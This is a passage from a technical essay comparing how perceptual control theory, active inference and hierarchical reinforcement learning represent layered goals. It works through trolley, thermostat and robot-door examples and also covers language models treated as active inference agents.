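The trolley shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. Multiplying out its second equation gives v' = K1K2(r − x) − K2v, which also describes a single loop that pushes in proportion to the remaining distance and brakes in proportion to the speed. Either controller would move the trolley along exactly the same path, so no recording of that path could reveal whether the controller contained a target speed. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes a real case where the structure was known. The arm ran on a hierarchy of loops, yet a three-constant model of a weight on a damped spring closely reproduced its movements. The trolley's error equation is also that of a damped spring. To tell the structures apart, an experimenter would have to find the intermediate signal and change it, for example by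 capping the target speed at 1 metre per second.

### A balancing robot

Engineers can test whether layered loops work better, often by using an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod hinged to a cart. The cart has to keep moving to stop the rod from falling over. Moving the weight to the right requires first rolling the cart to the left, so that the rod leans to the right.

Powers (1999), in *An experiment with a simple method for controlling an inverted pendulum*, balanced a simulated inverted pendulum with a hierarchy of five simple loops. The user chose a position with the mouse, and the loops moved the weight there. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, point out that this design could settle at the origin even when the set point was somewhere else. They used a later version without the fourth level. Its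 top loop turns the error in the weight's position into a target for the weight's speed. The second loop sets a target for the horizontal distance between cart and weight, the third sets one for the cart's speed, and the bottom loop pushes the cart.

They compared it with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a weighted total of squared errors and effort. The regulator is close to the utility account of goals, since its designers score the possible outcomes and it achieves the best score, at least in a simplified linear model of the cart. In simulation, a push of 5 newtons for 1.5 seconds hardly moved the cart under layered control, while the regulator took nearly 6 seconds to settle. On a two-wheeled Lego robot, the layered controller kept the tilt error to about 2 degrees. The robot swung back and forth by about 5 degrees under both the regulator and a simple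 proportional controller.

Mansell and Huddy cite this work as confirming that the hierarchy balances better under disturbances. The simulation supports that, but the evidence from the physical robot is weaker. Johnson and colleagues could not deliver the same push twice, so they ran the formal disturbance test only on the layered controller. They had tuned all the gains by hand, and another team's well-tuned regulator had kept a similar robot within about 3 degrees. A regulator is optimal only for the weights its designers choose, and one with different weights might have resisted the push better.

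The layered robot fell over when the researchers moved the set point too far in one step, because the large error at the top level produced large motor forces at the bottom level.

The trouble with Powers's fourth level suggests that adding levels helps only if they are the right ones. Hawker (2021), in *Can Control Hierarchies be Developed and Optimised Progressively?*, observes that robot designers typically build their hierarchies by rule of thumb, with inconsistent results. Many roboticists have seen little to gain from Powers's theory. Moore attributes this to their training as control engineers, who take negative feedback for granted.

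### From cursors to principles

Close fits are easy to get in tracking tasks because anyone who does the task well follows the target. In the 28-person study, the regular target swung 500 pixels to either side of the centre, and people typically missed it by about 26 pixels. These figures imply a correlation of more than .99 between the person's cursor and the target. Predicting that the cursor is always on the target could therefore match the early study's r = .99 without modelling any loop. The two fitted models did only slightly better than this prediction, missing the person's cursor by about 24 pixels at best.

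In tracking tasks, the experimenter also chooses the variable, measures it many times a second and tells people where to keep it. For abstract goals, such as being a considerate driver, nobody has a comparable measurement of how considerate the driver feels, or a disturbance that changes that feeling by a known amount. Moore notes that Powers said little about how the brain computes its higher perceptions.

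Some work covers slightly higher levels of the hierarchy. Mansell and Huddy mention a control model of how people choose work schedules for nurses, and Moore describes a speech synthesizer that adjusts its pronunciation while talking so that its estimated intelligibility stays high. The synthesizer shows that a machine can control something as abstract as being understood if engineers can build a sensor for it, but not that people's principles work this way.

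Comparisons with rival theories are rare. Mansell and Huddy distinguish between a model that behaves roughly like people, one that fits their data closely, and one that fits better than a competing theory's model. As of 2020, they could cite many models of the second kind but very few of the third. Samples have often been tiny too. In 2017, Parker and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had checked a person's fitted model against data from a later date. One had five participants, and the other's only participant was its author.

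*Degrees of Freedom in Behavior* tests control theory against its rivals. Participants controlled a cursor in two dimensions while the experimenter disturbed it, and their movements formed patterns that looked like those of a "coordinative structure", a group of muscles that act as one unit. If the muscles were acting as one unit, disturbing the cursor in one dimension should have produced a response in the other. It did so only when the task itself linked the two. This counts against the coordinative structure explanation, but it supports separate control loops working side by side more than it supports loops stacked in levels.

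Other evidence seems to go against the theory. Some people who have lost their sense of touch and of where their limbs are can still make certain movements without seeing what they are doing. Under the theory, these movements should fail because the control loop has nothing to sense. Morris and colleagues suggest that these people may be controlling an imagined or remembered perception, but accept that this needs testing. Unless someone can measure the imagined perception independently, this explanation makes the theory very hard to refute.

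### Goals that do not form a tree

The examples so far have had one goal at the top and a single chain of subgoals below it. Diagrams of goals often branch like a tree, in which each subgoal serves exactly one higher goal. Real subgoals often serve several. Mansell and Huddy report simulations in which two higher loops together set the reference value of one lower loop, each with its own connection strength. If the higher outputs are o1 and o2 and the strengths are w1 and w2, the lower set point is

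r = w1o1 + w2o2

Suppose a deadline adds two hours to how late someone plans to stay at work, and wanting to avoid rush-hour traffic adds another half hour. Cancelling the deadline reduces the set point from two and a half hours to half an hour. So removing a goal removes its subgoals only if nothing else supports them. If the two contributions had opposite signs, the goals would conflict. Powers's levels allow several higher goals to contribute to the same subgoal, because a layered network doesn't have to be a tree.

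The model has a harder time with cases where a problem at a lower level should change a higher-level goal. The trolley's higher loop sets the speed target but senses only position, so if a wheel jams at 5 metres, the target stays at 1.5 metres per second indefinitely. A person would inspect the wheel, or might decide that 5 metres was far enough. The web agents that kept repeating the same few actions were stuck in much the same way as the trolley.

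Perceptual control theory handles persistent error through reorganisation, which changes the loops themselves by trial and error and is separate from passing set points down. Morris and colleagues cite a neuroscience review that concluded that the levels interact dynamically and that higher elements last longer or are more stable. They consider this highly compatible with Powers's hierarchy. Stable higher elements fit the rule that lower loops should be faster, but interaction between levels could well involve more upward signalling than a hierarchy of set points provides.

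The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch raised a more radical objection in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945). If an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can describe its preferences, because A would have to rank above itself. McCulloch argued that even a small network of nerve cells could produce circular preferences reliably, so they need not be mistakes. He called this arrangement a heterarchy, as opposed to a hierarchy, which has a highest value.

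Goals arranged in layers can produce the same circle. Suppose the heating agent has three equally important goals and is choosing between three plans.

| Goal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Boiler | Heat pump | Insulation |
| Low cost | Heat pump | Insulation | Boiler |
| Quiet | Insulation | Boiler | Heat pump |

If the agent compares two plans at a time and picks the one that ranks higher on more goals, it prefers the boiler to the heat pump, the heat pump to insulation, and insulation to the boiler. Its preferences are circular even though each goal's ranking is consistent. The circle disappears if the agent instead gives every plan a fixed score on each goal and adds up the scores, since the totals can always be put in order. McCulloch's argument therefore rules out a single scale of value for some agents, but not Powers's levels, which sort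 goals by the kind of perception they involve rather than by importance.

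## Goals as predictions that an agent acts to make true

In perceptual control theory, a higher loop sends a set point down to a lower one. In active inference, the higher level sends down a prediction, and the lower level acts until the prediction is correct. The agent assigns each prediction a precision, which is its confidence in the prediction, measured as the inverse of the variance. A forecast with a standard deviation of half a degree has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4.

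The theory measures how badly a model predicts by surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the agent sensed. An observation given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.6. To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to sum over every possible cause of what it senses, which is usually impractical. It instead minimizes free energy, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprise.

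### One reading and one expectation

Suppose a heating agent's thermometer reads s, the agent expects the office to be at η degrees, and its belief about the actual temperature is μ. The reading has precision πs and the expectation has precision πp. If the uncertainties follow normal distributions, the free energy, leaving out terms that stay constant, is

F = ½πs(s − μ)² + ½πp(μ − η)²

The first term grows when the belief disagrees with the thermometer, and the second when it disagrees with the expectation. The agent can reduce F by changing its belief. The slope of F with respect to μ is πp(μ − η) − πs(s − μ), which is zero when

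μ = (πs s + πp η) / (πs + πp)

So the belief settles at an average of the reading and the expectation, weighted by their precisions. The agent can also reduce F by heating the office, which changes s. The slope with respect to s is πs(s − μ), so the agent pushes the reading with a drive of πs(μ − s). Substituting the value of μ gives

drive = πsπp / (πs + πp) × (η − s)

This is a control loop with a set point of η and a gain of πsπp/(πs + πp). The table shows what happens when the thermometer reads 10 and the agent expects 20.

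| Sensory precision πs | Prior precision πp | Belief μ | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 19.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

With πs at 1 and πp at 9, the agent believes that the office is at 19 degrees while the thermometer reads 10, and it heats strongly. Lowering πp to 0.1 leaves the target at 20 but cuts the drive to about a tenth of its earlier strength. An unreliable thermometer also weakens the drive, because the gain is always lower than the smaller of the two precisions.

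If the drive determines how fast the heater's output changes, the output accumulates error like the integrator described earlier. In steady weather, all four agents then bring the office to 20 degrees, and the belief that it is at 20 becomes true. Judged by temperature alone, they look like ordinary integral controllers. To tell them apart, an experimenter could make the thermometer noisier and give the agent time to notice. A loop with a fixed gain would respond to a given error as strongly as before, while an agent that estimates precision would respond less. Engineers also design some ordinary controllers to allow for noise, so a weaker response would not prove that the agent makes predictions.

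### Deriving a standard controller

Most industrial controllers are of a type called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Their output combines the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived this controller from free energy. Their agent senses a variable s, its rate of change s' and the rate of change of that, s''. When the agent is very confident in a constant target η, its output changes at the rate

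a' = π0(η − s) − π1s' − π2s''

where π0, π1 and π2 are the precisions of the three readings. Adding up these changes over time gives a PID controller, with π0 as the integral gain, π1 as the proportional gain and π2 as the derivative gain. The office agent behaves consistently with this, since its gain approaches πs as πp becomes very large.

Baltieri and Buckley tested a version without the derivative part as the cruise control of a simulated car, with a target of 10 kilometres per hour. An outside force such as wind, which was not in the controller's model, pushed the car off its target speed, and the controller brought it back. When they let the controller adjust its own precisions to reduce free energy, it countered the force faster, but the car's speed and acceleration fluctuated more. They could separately tune the response to a new target by changing the precision the controller gave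 to its model of how the car moves.

The derivation requires the agent to have some odd beliefs. The agent must believe that the world settles at the target almost at once, and that an action changes the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration by the same amount. Baltieri and Buckley fairly argue that a controller needs only a rough model, but a factory's PID controller doesn't contain these beliefs in any form an engineer could read. The derivation shows that one can describe the controller as predicting, and gives a new interpretation of its gains.

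In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), Baltieri and Buckley compared two controllers that had to stop a simulated 1-kilogram block at a chosen point on a frictionless surface. One was an active inference agent whose model included an imaginary spring that pulled the block to that point and an imaginary damper that slowed it. The other was a standard controller that estimated the block's motion as accurately as it could and then calculated the best push. When an outside force appeared that neither model included, the standard controller misjudged the motion and let the block drift away, while the active inference agent kept it in place. They show that the agent did this through integral control. An engineer could also add an integrator to the standard controller, so the result supports using integrators more than it supports giving an agent false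 beliefs.

### Comparing plans by expected free energy

The office agent's free energy depends on its current reading, so it can't tell the agent which of two plans would work better tomorrow. For planning, active inference uses expected free energy. The agent has prior preferences, a probability distribution p(o) that gives high probability to the outcomes o it prefers. It also predicts how likely each outcome is under each plan. The version in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) amounts to

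G(plan) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[information gained]

where E means the average over the outcomes the agent predicts for that plan. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

Suppose the agent gives a comfortable office a preference of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1. The first term is then 0.105 for a comfortable office and 2.303 for a cold one. The agent could use electric heaters, which have a known 80% chance of keeping the office comfortable, but it would learn nothing from them. Or it could try an old boiler that has an even chance of working. The office will certainly be comfortable if the boiler works and cold if it doesn't. Either way, the agent will learn whether the boiler works, and resolving that uncertainty is worth ln 2, or 0.693.

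| Plan | Expected cost of outcomes | Information gained | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heaters | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Old boiler | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The agent tries the boiler, even though the heaters are more likely to keep people warm. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, G would be 0.929 for the heaters and 1.614 for the boiler, and the agent would choose the heaters. With equal preferences for both outcomes, the first term of G would be the same for every plan, and the agent would choose the plan it expected to learn the most from.

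Without the information term, the agent would maximize the expected value of ln p(o), which is an ordinary utility function. Samuel Gershman, in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), therefore calls this kind of planning a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory, as long as the utilities and log-probabilities match. Conversely, one can turn any utility function over a finite list of outcomes into prior preferences by exponentiating the utilities and scaling the results to add up to 1.

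Prior preferences therefore contain more than a set point does. In the earlier example, the set point of 20 did not determine whether the agent should keep a dependable old boiler or replace it with a riskier new one. A normal distribution centred on 20 makes utility fall with the square of the error, so the agent keeps the old boiler if the value of gaining information is ignored. A distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of 20 makes utility fall with the size of the error, so the agent replaces it.

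The notation makes it easy to confuse preferences with predictions. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that papers use the letter P for both an agent's prior preferences and its predictions, although the two distributions usually differ. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preference about some variable as preferring whatever it predicts for that variable, which differs from giving every outcome the same preference.

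It is also unclear why an agent that minimizes free energy should minimize expected free energy as well. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) connects the two by adding priors to the agent's model. Minimizing ordinary free energy in this enlarged model amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. In the paper's experiments, the added priors made the agents seek information. This makes the theory more unified, but the information seeking now comes from priors that the modeller chose to add.

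### Passing down goals and their precision

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, apply these ideas to layered goals. Citing Powers, they model each level of a control hierarchy as setting the preferred outcomes, or set points, of the level below. They add a motivational hierarchy, which sets the precision of those preferences and determines which goals matter at the moment, while the control hierarchy determines how to reach them. Their example is a person in a restaurant deciding about dessert.

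| Level | Control | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Food within reach invites grabbing | Hunger |
| Middle | In a restaurant, one asks the waiter | "I'm on a diet" |
| High | Today there is a buffet | Today is my birthday |

In the control hierarchy, the belief "I'm dining in a restaurant" changes slowly. It sets a series of preferred states for the level below, such as having read the menu and having called the waiter. That level selects actions that lead through these states, and the lowest level turns the actions into set points for muscles and organs. The lower levels also send back information about how well the predictions match what happens, so the higher levels can revise their plans. The trolley with the jammed wheel lacked this feedback, so its higher loop kept setting the same target speed.

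The motivational hierarchy might infer that the diet matters more than cake. It then lowers the precision of the preference for sweet tastes and raises the precision of the preference for signs of abstinence, such as having picked the healthy option. The person still prefers the taste of cake, but this now has little effect on what they do. On a birthday, the precisions can shift back. Lowering πp from 9 to 0.1 had the same effect on the office agent, which still expected 20 degrees but hardly used the heating. The hierarchies of control loops described earlier pass down only set points, so they have no comparable way to keep a goal while reducing its influence. Precision can resolve conflicts between goals as long as the precision estimates are sound.

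Those estimates can go wrong. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, progress towards a goal makes it look more achievable, which raises the precision of the plan and makes the person pursue it harder. This could explain why people find it hard to abandon a nearly finished task, even when the reward is small. Overtraining can also give a lower level so much precision that signals from higher levels no longer affect it. The lower level then carries on after its results have lost their value. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that this happens in habits and compulsions. An AI agent with the same fault would continue a subtask after the user had changed the request.

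Little direct evidence supports the two hierarchies. The paper's worked example is a simulated game with only one level, in which a player, over 16 trials, either accepts a low offer or waits for a higher one that may never come. Pezzulo and colleagues match the hierarchies to regions of the brain, but list as an open question whether higher levels influence lower ones by setting their goals.

### The dark room

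An agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this puzzle in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone revived it in 2020 in *The Dark Room Problem*. They note that hunger alone doesn't solve the problem, because a person lying in the dark can predict perfectly well that they will, as the philosopher Colin Klein put it, get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

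The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes between how varied an agent's sensations are and how surprising they are given what the agent expects. People don't expect to live in dark rooms, so being in one surprises them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* observes that a bat might not be surprised. For the office agent, a thermometer stuck at 10 degrees is completely predictable in the everyday sense, but with πs at 1 and πp at 9 it gives a free energy of 45 for as long as the agent expects 20.

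*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) replies that an agent that minimizes prediction error over the long term will leave the room to learn about the world. The information term in expected free energy rewards this learning.

Sun and Firestone accept that an expectation of not staying in dark rooms would get the agent out, but they worry that the same move explains everything. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute about behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner claimed that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky answered that "reinforcing" then no longer explains anything.

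A second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds that the appeal to curiosity doesn't specify whether predictions should improve over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. People also replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn, and a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip despite having no future predictions to improve.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that the theory is testable. Once researchers specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour has to follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. Similarly, the test for the controlled variable requires the experimenter to name the variable before disturbing it. This is easy for the simulated car, but nobody can list a person's initial expectations. If researchers infer them from the behaviour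 they want to explain, Sun and Firestone's criticism stands.

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes makes a broader case against the principle, which holds that anything that keeps itself intact can be described as minimizing free energy. He calls this an unfalsifiable tautology, as do some of its supporters. He judges it by whether it is useful, since mathematical theorems are also tautologies and some are very useful. He doesn't object to the separate, falsifiable hypothesis that the brain's cortex learns by predicting its inputs.

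To test whether it is useful to describe goals as predictions, Byrnes asks what happens when two thermostats share a heater that runs only if both call for heat. If one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 20, the heater runs only below 18, so the room stays near 18. If either thermostat can start the heater, the room stays near 20. This is easy to work out by treating the thermostats as control loops. If we instead say that one thermostat predicts 18 and the other predicts 20, we have to go back to the wiring to find out which prediction comes true. Byrnes also objects that calling a thermostat's set point a prediction hides how much the thermostat differs from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now to match one that will arrive later.

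Roman Leventov answers in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that control theory works best for machines that engineers have designed, while a general framework is more useful for brains and trained networks, whose structure nobody planned in detail. He cites an experiment that researchers designed using active inference. Neurons grown in a dish played a simulated version of the video game Pong and appeared to learn within five minutes. The experiment shows that active inference can suggest good experiments, but it doesn't rule out other explanations of the learning.

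Leventov also concedes that the free energy principle by itself is not a theory of agency, and prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. This seems the right way to defend active inference, because it makes active inference a hypothesis about particular systems that can be wrong about some of them.

### Wanting and expecting

On the traditional view, a thirsty person drinks because they want to quench their thirst and believe that water will do it. In predictive processing, they predict that they are drinking and then drink to make the prediction true. But as Sun and Firestone point out, they could remove the prediction error just as well by dropping the prediction, and this might be easier than finding water. Perhaps some predictions are impossible to revise, but "I drink when I'm thirsty" isn't one of them, because people revise it when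 they fast, go on hunger strike or learn that the water is unsafe.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision determines whether a prediction functions as a belief or a goal. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than their bodily ones. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and finds out she isn't very good may lower her expectations, and the goal then becomes a belief.

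Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. If the prediction that my hand is on the mug is to move my hand, I have to give little weight to the sensation that it is by my side. I then shouldn't be able to monitor the movement, but people correct a reach partway through when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speech and describes the weighting as zero-sum.

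The office example suggests that this objection is partly right. With πs at 1 and πp at 9, the agent heats hard only because it believes the office is 9 degrees warmer than the thermometer shows. With πs at 100 and πp at 1, it believes the office is at 10.1 degrees, and its drive is even larger, at 9.9. The weights in the average still add up to 1, but the agent multiplies the small remaining discrepancy by a sensory precision of 100. Strong action therefore doesn't require a badly false belief if the sensor is very good. An agent that treated a poor sensor's readings as that precise would react to noise.

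Pessimistic predictions are a more serious problem for this view. In Sun and Firestone's example, someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people acted to make their predictions true, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would encourage them. Likewise, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one. The simple equations do make an agent act to fulfill a pessimistic prediction. If the office is at 20 degrees and the agent confidently expects 10 (πs = 1, πp = 9), its drive is −9 and it cools a comfortable office.

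Expected free energy avoids the problem by keeping preferences separate from forecasts, so the person can predict a bad outcome without acting to bring it about. Suppose they assign a preference of 0.1 to drinking too much and 0.9 to stopping in time. They predict an 80% chance of drinking too much with a full wallet and a 30% chance with little cash. Ignoring the value of gaining information, expected free energy is 1.86 with the full wallet and 0.76 with little cash. They choose the lower value and leave the money at home.

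But this agent has two distributions, one for what it expects and one for what it wants. Sun and Firestone had complained that appeals to optimistic predictions reintroduce desires without acknowledging them, and the same applies here. Some supporters don't see this as a problem. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) distinguish between formulations of active inference and argue that the theory is compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) considers the dichotomy unnecessary and defines desire as a layered inference that ends in the precision of plans for action. In a point added in December 2024, Byrnes still finds it obvious that one can want something without expecting it, and has not seen a convincing treatment of this in the active inference literature.

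Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act are different problems. After a failed prediction, an agent can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it doesn't observe which action would have worked. Leventov responds that researchers should study the two processes both separately and as a coupled system. That is reasonable, but for an artificial agent it matters which of the two processes shaped its behaviour.

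### Language models as active inference agents

A language model that has learned only to predict text comes closer than people do to having no preferences separate from its predictions. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one based on those probabilities. Such a model might reproduce the pessimism problem. If its prompt is the log of an agent that has failed five times, the most likely continuation could be a sixth failure.

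*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as atypical active inference agents. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit explained that active inference researchers claim to have a very general theory of agency in living systems, yet language models are capable without being alive. The paper treats training as perception, because the model adjusts itself to reduce its errors in predicting text, and treats the model's outputs as actions. The outputs affect the world when people publish them, follow the plans in them or feed them into other software, and some of the effects end up in the text that trains later models.

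This view could also explain hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Kulveit and colleagues compare training to overhearing conversations that switch at random between years, places and speakers. A listener who hears a line about drawing a sword has to consider that it could come from history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and fictional worlds would seem as real to them as the actual one.

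According to Kulveit and colleagues, these models lacked a fast way to perceive the results of their own actions in 2023. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and a deployed model's actions mostly had no effect on the next one. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this feedback loop, each tighter than the one before. A model's published outputs could enter its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. They predicted that closing the loop would make models more self-aware, much as a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find themselves by waving a hand. They also predicted that models would acquire a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them into agents.

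The second prediction needs more than a closed loop. The office agent reduces its free energy in two ways, by adjusting its belief and by adjusting the room. Training on a fixed collection of text includes only the first. If a model's outputs make next year's internet more predictable, its successor will have lower prediction errors, but the training process doesn't trace that improvement to the outputs that caused it, so it doesn't reinforce the habit of producing them. Continuous learning from users' responses could reinforce that habit if the training rewarded outputs for making the responses easier to predict.

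Tool use has since closed the loop within a single task. The web agents described earlier receive a new page after each click, and coding agents can run a program and read its error messages. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues counted live web search as a minimal version of this loop. Today's agents repeat it many times in a task, usually with no change to the trained network. The agent that clicked on the wrong film saw the result of every later action and still never recovered, so seeing the results of its actions does not guarantee that an agent will correct its mistakes.

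In agentic training, a model attempts multi-step tasks and the consequences of its actions change the network, but usually through rewards rather than prediction error. Wen (2025) observes in *The Missing Reward* that even proposals for agents to learn from their own experience rely on people to engineer the reward functions. Developers deliberately trained these agents to pursue goals, so the agents' skill at doing so is weak evidence for a drive that arises from prediction alone.

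The mathematics of prior preferences still applies to some of this training. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original predictions while they reward it for good outputs. In the standard form of this method, the ideal result gives each output a probability proportional to

p0 × exp(R/β)

where p0 is the output's original probability, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%. If the second answer earns 3 more units of reward and β is 1, its probability rises to 69%. That figure is no longer a forecast of what a person would write. It mixes the original forecast with the developers' preferences, and nobody could separate the two by looking at the trained model's probabilities alone.

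Wen argues that active inference could let agents learn from experience without people constantly redesigning their rewards. An agent that minimized expected free energy would have its own reason to explore. It would still need prior preferences that specify which outcomes to aim for, and choosing those preferences is much the same as designing a reward.

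## Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn more numerical rewards. On a long task, the reward may arrive only at the end, when it gives little information about which of several hundred actions helped. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that carries them out, so the worker can learn from rewards along the way. This looks much like a higher control loop setting the target of a lower one, though how closely depends on what the worker is rewarded for.

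### Feudal learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built an agent that had to find a hidden goal in a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and gave every region its own manager. A manager could order the one below it to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within its present region, but only the lowest level moved the agent.

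Under their main principle, which they called reward hiding, a manager rewards the one below it only for obeying. If the order is "east" and the lower manager goes north, it earns nothing, even if it happens to find the goal. If it obeys a foolish order, it earns the full reward. Under a second principle, information hiding, each level does not know what orders its own manager has received. Similarly, the trolley's speed loop matched a target speed without any information about the 20-metre mark.

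The feudal agent started out slower than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy, because it wasted many moves on orders it couldn't yet carry out. Later it learned much faster. It could decide that the goal was in another part of the maze and go straight there, using skills the lower levels had learned before the top level had ever succeeded. The same thing happened after the researchers moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the systems, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much. At one spot, the hierarchy's boundaries between regions led the agent to learn to go north when going south would have been better.

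The feudal worker receives only a label, such as "east", and learns from its rewards which moves carry it out. Unlike a thermostat, it has no set point to compare with a reading. The training signal compares the result with the order, so the worker doesn't need to do so once training is over. It still corrects for familiar disturbances, because it chooses each move according to where it is. If an unfamiliar disturbance throws it off course, it may have no error signal.

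Dayan and Hinton also describe a system by Jameson that was closer to a control loop. The high-level agent set target trajectories, and the low-level agent's reward depended on the squared distance from them. The two agents learned together to balance an upright pole.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside. Door A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal. Door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. A worker told only to leave the room as quickly as possible picks door A, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

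Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards. A policy is recursively optimal if it does each subtask as well as possible, given how it does the smaller subtasks within it, regardless of what the subtask is for. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it does the overall task as well as the hierarchy allows, even if it does some subtask less well as a result. Door A is recursively optimal, but Door B is hierarchically optimal because it adds 2 steps to the worker's subtask and saves 6 afterwards.

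One remedy is to give the worker a penalty that depends on where it ends up. With a penalty of 10 for finishing at door A and 4 for finishing at door B, the totals are 13 and 9, so the worker picks B. The penalties have to be fairly accurate. If A's penalty were only 3 more than B's, this worker would still choose correctly, but a worker starting 1 step from A and 5 from B would choose A and need 11 steps instead of 9.

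Setting the right penalty for each door requires solving the part of the task beyond the doors, which the worker was supposed to be able to ignore. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them. It always reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and may be no faster than learning without a hierarchy. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another remedy, which is to give the subtask more information about its context, such as the robot's destination. The worker then has to learn to leave the room separately for each destination. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because if a subtask ignores its context, an agent can learn it once and reuse it everywhere.

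Dietterich also gives a more extreme example, in which the robot can walk back through the doors and the programmer defines the second room's subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the quickest way to finish is to go back through a door. The robot therefore moves back and forth between the rooms forever, completing every subtask by the shortest route but never reaching the goal.

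An agent can therefore meet a subgoal perfectly and still harm the goal that the subgoal serves. A higher control loop that sensed the distance to the goal would eventually detect an error, but only after the robot had gone through door A. The loop also could not prevent this next time if its only command was "leave the room".

According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had missed the problem because their subtasks could end in only one state. Similarly, only one value of the controlled variable matches a set point. The problem arises when a subgoal doesn't specify something that matters to the higher goal, such as which door to use.

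### Options and target states

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed a looser kind of subtask called an option. An option is a policy that responds to what the agent senses and has its own rule for when to stop. "Leave the room" could be an option, but so could "follow the wall for ten steps", which has no set point. A basic control loop, such as a thermostat, has no stopping rule, but an agent that works through a list of subgoals needs one to know when to move on.

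Getting agents to discover useful options for themselves proved difficult. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that learned options often collapse. Either an option stops after every step and the manager makes all the decisions, or a single option runs for the whole task and the worker makes them all.

Their own system, HIRO, avoids this by having the manager set a new goal at fixed intervals. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. The manager chooses a desired change g in the robot's position and posture. If the robot moves from state s to state s′, the worker's reward is

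reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance between the target, s + g, and the state the robot has reached. The goal for the next step is

g′ = s + g − s′

so the target stays in the same place as the robot moves. In one dimension, suppose the robot is at 2 metres and the manager asks for a change of +5, which puts the target at 7. If the robot moves to 3, the reward is −4 and the remaining goal is +4. In the language of control loops, s + g is the set point, g′ is the error, and the reward is minus the size of the error. The worker also receives the error as an input at every step, even after training, which makes HIRO much more like a stacked control loop than the feudal maze was.

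Unlike the trolley's position loop, HIRO's manager directs a worker that keeps changing. An order that once made the robot fall over may later make it walk 5 metres, so the manager's past experience becomes misleading. HIRO relabels this experience by replacing each original order with whichever of ten candidates is most likely to make the current worker repeat the actions it took at the time. By reusing old experience, the robot learned to push a block out of its way and to use a block as a bridge in a few million steps of practice, equivalent to a few days of real time.

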